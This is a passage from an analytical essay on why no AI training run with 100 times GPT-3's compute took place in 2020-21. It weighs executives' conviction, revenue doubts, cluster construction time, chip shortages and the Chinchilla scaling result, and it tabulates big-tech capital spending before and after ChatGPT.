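All these comparisons rely on disclosed models and machines. Gwern worried in 2022 that Chinese research was "going stealth in an arms race" and wrote that China had started to conceal its largest supercomputers, though he doubted it would matter. One of those machines, Sunway OceanLight, was the first AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues know of with more than 100,000 chips. So little is known about it that they were unsure whether to count its processors as AI chips. They also cannot tell whether the rise in China's share of capacity, from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, was real or came from gaps in their data.

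An intelligence agency or a weapons laboratory could do a training run with 100 times GPT-3's compute at an existing site, and outsiders might not notice. About 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete the run in 90 days. Colossus needs about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, so 10,000 would need about 15 megawatts. That is only slightly more than Summit's 13, so the cluster would not need an unusual building.

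Hiding a run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would be much harder. It would need about 100,000 H100s for the same 90 days and draw around 150 megawatts, as much electricity as 125,000 American households use. The agency would have to get the chips from one of very few suppliers, and satellite images could reveal the power lines and cooling equipment. The agency could avoid some of these problems by using older or slower chips over a longer period. It could also rent capacity from a cloud company under a classified contract, and the building would then look like any other data centre.

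## Why the jump did not come within months

No known training run of 2020 or 2021 came close to using 100 times as much computation as GPT-3. The main reason seems to be that hardly any executive wanted to pay for a run that large. Even a determined firm would have struggled to finish one within months, because it would first have had to build a much larger cluster than anyone is known to have used for training at the time.

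### Executives who did not share OpenAI's belief

Gwern thought OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he wrote that Google's laboratories had the hardware, budgets and people to go beyond GPT-3, but not the vision. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, as saying that deep learning needed data, computation and the conviction that combining them would work.

In Gwern's view, Google Brain and DeepMind held back for different reasons. Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, preferred projects that might soon improve a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind, which belonged to the same parent company, expected to reach general intelligence piece by piece, by finding the right algorithm for each of the brain's abilities. It would spend heavily on an algorithm only once it seemed able to solve a hard problem, and its secure funding gave it no reason to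 gamble. OpenAI had less money and could not have beaten DeepMind with the same approach, so it had little to lose by betting on scale.

Gwern also warned against assuming that people will use a resource because it exists. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that supercomputers were nearing the power of the human brain and should show intelligence "any day now". Gwern argued that nobody had tried because, as Moravec had said, the machines' owners kept them for other work. The deep learning boom began in 2012, when a graduate student trained a network on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

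Gwern was partly wrong about DeepMind. In October 2020 he noted that no new model had passed 17 billion parameters, and within about four weeks DeepMind began training Gopher, which had 280 billion. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues report in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) that the run took 920 hours on 4,096 of Google's TPU v3 chips. DeepMind had to assemble a text collection and design the model first, so the project must have been under way when Gwern wrote. Still, Gopher used only 1.6 times as much computation as GPT-3, so DeepMind had matched OpenAI's scale rather than attempting a run a hundred times larger.

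Google's co-founder Sergey Brin later agreed with part of Gwern's diagnosis in a talk at Stanford, *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). According to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, he said that Google underinvested after its researchers published the transformer design, that it "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute", and that it was too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things". Brin was describing the years after 2017, so his remarks better explain why Google did not build GPT-3 first than how it responded to GPT-3.

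David Luan attributed Google's difficulties to the way it divided computation internally, through a "Brain Credit Marketplace", according to Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a machine-made summary of an interview with him. Luan led Google's work on large language models and co-led Google Brain, according to Chartable's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, which covers the same interview. On this account, some researchers may have believed in training larger models but lacked the chips to do it.

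Google's internal records could distinguish between the two explanations. If Google lacked conviction, few people will have proposed a very large run. If the problem was how it allocated chips, the records will include proposals that never got enough of them. The explanations overlap, though, because a convinced chief executive could have overridden the marketplace.

In August 2020 another participant in an online discussion told Gwern that rivals did not need to share OpenAI's philosophy. Larger models clearly worked better, the participant argued, so companies would scale up "one paper at a time" and catch up within a handful of years at most. Gwern replied that a handful of years could decide who got there first. The participant's forecast fits the next two years well, when Microsoft and Nvidia, DeepMind, and Google each published a model that took 1.6 to 8 times as much computation to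 train as GPT-3.

### Money without proof of a return

Jones had compared the price of a large run with the whole budget of a technology company, but a research group controls only a small part of that budget. Gwern argued in 2021 that GPT-3 had used up what ordinary industrial research budgets could spare, and that a much larger model would need spending on a different scale. He still thought the sums were small by other standards, and compared them with a tenth of the cost of a failed drug.

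Companies also had good reason to hesitate, because a hundredfold run would have cost at least $364 million at Jones's main price, and in 2020 no language model had earned anything close to that. An executive could believe that a larger model would predict text better and still doubt that customers would pay for it.

The evidence supports both doubts about revenue and disbelief in scaling as explanations, at different levels of spending. If disbelief in scaling was the obstacle, spending should have risen once researchers were persuaded, even without sales, whereas doubts about revenue should have delayed large spending until after commercial success. Before ChatGPT showed how many people would use such a model, Google had trained PaLM for about $12 million and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 for about $78 million, at rental prices. Missing revenue therefore did not prevent runs costing tens of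 millions of dollars, but every known run that cost hundreds of millions came after ChatGPT.

xAI's Grok 4 shows that a developer did not need large revenue of its own, only investors who expected it. By 2025 those investors had seen OpenAI's sales. Jones had asked investors in 2020 to act before anyone had made such sales.

Waiting also saved money, because the price of a training run with 100 times GPT-3's compute fell from about $460 million in 2020 to about $120 million in 2022. A company that did not believe it was in a race could save more than $300 million by waiting those two years.

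### The time needed to build a cluster

Once a company had committed the money, it would have needed the machines. Nvidia had announced the A100 in May 2020 and was already shipping it to customers. If A100s ran as efficiently as they later did for GPT-4, a hundredfold run lasting 90 days would need:

3.14 × 10^25 ÷ (312 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 39,000 chips

With servers and networking, these chips would have cost about $1.2 billion. The chips already in use were much slower. At the speed reached in Gopher's training, DeepMind's 4,096 TPUs would have needed about six and a half years to complete the run, and completing it in 90 days would have required about 109,000 TPUs.

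Meta's Research SuperCluster is an example of how long construction took in those years. In January 2022, Meta announced that the first part of the cluster was working, with 6,080 A100s. It said the team had taken about a year and a half to go from a shared planning document to a working cluster, and that the pandemic and a shortage of chip-making capacity had made parts hard to get. A training run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have taken those 6,080 chips about 19 months. Meta planned to reach 16,000 chips by the middle of 2022 but did not finish until 2023.

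Assembly itself can be much quicker. Nvidia said it assembled Selene, which had 2,240 A100s, in less than a month. But Nvidia made the chips, and Selene had only about a seventeenth of the 39,000 needed. A company ordering that many would also have had to find a building, electricity and network equipment for them.

The chip shortage made larger training runs harder. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern wrote in May 2022 that the shortage was continuing, that many people had never got an A100, and that five-year-old V100s were still heavily used. Google, DeepMind and Facebook had been investing heavily in chips, but he expected those chips to start running only over the following two years.

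The shortage is a weaker explanation for the richest buyers. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $10.6 billion in the year to January 2022, so a $1.2 billion order would have been about a ninth of a year's sales. Nvidia could probably have filled it over several quarters, at the expense of other customers. Google designed its own chips and did not have to wait for Nvidia's, though it still depended on outside factories. If the shortage was decisive, some company must have placed a very large order in 2020 and waited for it, but no such order is known.

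Networking was less of an obstacle than Jones feared, at least for clusters of a few thousand chips. Google grouped its TPUs into pods of 1,024, with fast connections inside each pod. DeepMind spread Gopher over four pods by pipelining, in which each group of chips handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. Rae and colleagues found that pipelining took only 9% of the chips' time with larger batches of text, and about twice that with smaller ones. But a hundredfold run in 90 days would have needed more than 100 pods, and Gopher's results on four are weak evidence of how well that many would have worked together.

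Developers also had to learn how to keep such runs stable. In July 2020 one of Jones's readers wondered whether a team had to train a model with 100 billion parameters before it could train one with a trillion. DeepMind's experience with Gopher gives this idea some support. DeepMind had to limit the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters more tightly for its two largest models than for the smaller ones, and Rae and colleagues later found that their method of saving memory had reduced performance somewhat. A company could tolerate such an error in a run costing a few million dollars, but a careful one would want to find it on a smaller model before spending several hundred million.

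### Chinchilla and the size of models

Most forecasters in 2020 assumed that a hundredfold increase in computation would go into a far larger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that much of the increase should go into training on more text. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and amount of text. All three methods gave nearly the same result, with the number of parameters and the number of tokens growing at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of the computation.

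Kaplan and colleagues reached a different answer partly because of how they ran their experiments. During training, developers gradually make smaller adjustments to the model, following a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some measurements partway through. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it would have been with a shorter schedule, and contributed to the advice to spend most extra computation on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were very small.

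DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and 1.4 trillion training tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. This is the only direct comparison at that scale.

The rule changes the computation that the forecasts in parameters implied:

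| Model size | GPT-3 multiple by Kaplan and colleagues' rule | GPT-3 multiple by Hoffmann and colleagues' rule | Tokens by the newer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 1 | 12 | 3.7 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 11 | 400 | 21 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 255 | 41,000 | 216 trillion |

Under the newer rule, a run with 100 times GPT-3's computation should produce a model of about 500 billion parameters, less than three times GPT-3's size, trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B is close to this. In May 2022, Gwern accordingly predicted that PaLM's 540 billion parameters would be the largest size that dense models would reach, and no developer is known to have released a larger one by the end of 2023.

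Chinchilla helps explain why forecasts of 100 trillion parameters failed. DeepMind published the result only in March 2022, too late to explain why no hundredfold larger training run took place in 2020 or 2021. Developers also kept spending on computation after it was published. OpenAI's training run for GPT-4 began about two months later and used eight times as much computation as PaLM's.

The result also weakens the argument that a shortage of text held developers back at first. Under the older rule, which they believed at the time, a hundredfold run needed only about 1 trillion tokens. DeepMind's collection for Gopher held 2.35 trillion. From March 2022, the same run appeared to need ten times that 1 trillion.

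Developers later used more text per parameter than the new rule recommended. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that many developers train smaller models on far more text because such models are cheaper to use. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. A company with millions of users has a strong reason to accept less efficient training to lower the cost of each query.

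### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six months earlier, Gwern had expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. In notes added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he described ChatGPT as the "Sputnik moment" that GPT-3 had not been. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded by ordering Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and build a competitor, Gemini.

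About a year after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which probably took 160 times as much computation as GPT-3. So the reaction Jones expected from executives in 2020 did happen, and it produced a very large model within about the time he had allowed. But existing models were already much larger than GPT-3 by then. Gemini Ultra took about 20 times as much computation as PaLM and only 2.4 times as much as GPT-4.

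The effect on total investment took longer to appear. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta reported the following capital expenditure, which covers buildings and ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

| Year | Alphabet | Meta | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $22 billion | $16 billion | $38 billion |
| 2021 | $25 billion | $19 billion | $44 billion |
| 2022 | $31 billion | $32 billion | $64 billion |
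| 2023 | $32 billion | $28 billion | $60 billion |
| 2024 | $53 billion | $39 billion | $92 billion |
| 2025 | $91 billion | $72 billion | $164 billion |

Alphabet and Meta's combined spending rose by 45% in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT was released, and then fell slightly in 2023. The steep rise began in 2024. However, companies bought many more AI chips in 2023, even though these two did not spend more overall. Nvidia's data-centre sales more than tripled, from $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the following year.

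AI developers' spending continued to rise into 2026, when Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much on computing and infrastructure in one quarter as in all of 2023. Much of this spending pays for answering users' questions and running experiments, so the total doesn't measure spending on larger final training runs.

GPT-4's training run ended almost four months before ChatGPT launched, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it. ChatGPT's effect on the growth of the largest runs is also hard to detect. The largest known training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3's publication to GPT-4's, and about fivefold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3. Each rate is based on only two models, so the difference is too small to mean much.

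ChatGPT may still have made a difference. Sustaining the same growth rate costs more every year, and a company that could spend $78 million on an unproven product might not have spent $500 million. Without ChatGPT, the trend might have slowed after 2023. The launch also increased the number of competitors, which a record of only the largest runs does not capture. Judging ChatGPT's effect on spending would require the spending plans for 2024 and 2025 that companies made before November 2022, and none of the leading developers has published these.

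### How much faster it could have gone

On one reading of the record, Jones was wrong only about how quickly spending would grow. Companies did eventually spend the money, and their models improved. On this view, the hardware overhang was real in 2020, and executives left it unused for two or three years.

The other explanation is that the supply of chips and the difficulty of using them may have set the pace, whatever executives believed. The steadiness of the trend supports this, because if a large amount of capacity had been available to any company willing to use it, some company should have gone far above the trend. Even xAI, which moved quickly, did not. It said it built the first part of Colossus, with 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, and it released Grok 3 about 19 months after announcing the company in July 2023. Yet Grok 3's training compute was close to what the existing trend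 implied.

A steady trend is weak evidence for this second reading, because cautious managers who approve a somewhat larger budget each year would produce one too. The date by which a fully committed company could have finished is more informative. If a company had ordered 39,000 A100s at the end of July 2020 and taken 18 months to get them working, as Meta did with a much smaller cluster, it would have started training in early 2022 and finished a 90-day run around the end of April. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which used about two thirds as much computation as that run would have, in August.

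On these assumptions, a company with conviction and unlimited money would have finished a run of this size only a few months before GPT-4. This estimate depends heavily on the construction time. Meta built its cluster during a pandemic and without the urgency that Jones imagined, so a company in a hurry might have been quicker. If construction had taken only nine months, the run could have ended in July 2021, a year after Jones's post and a year before GPT-4. Executives' reluctance would then explain much more of the delay.
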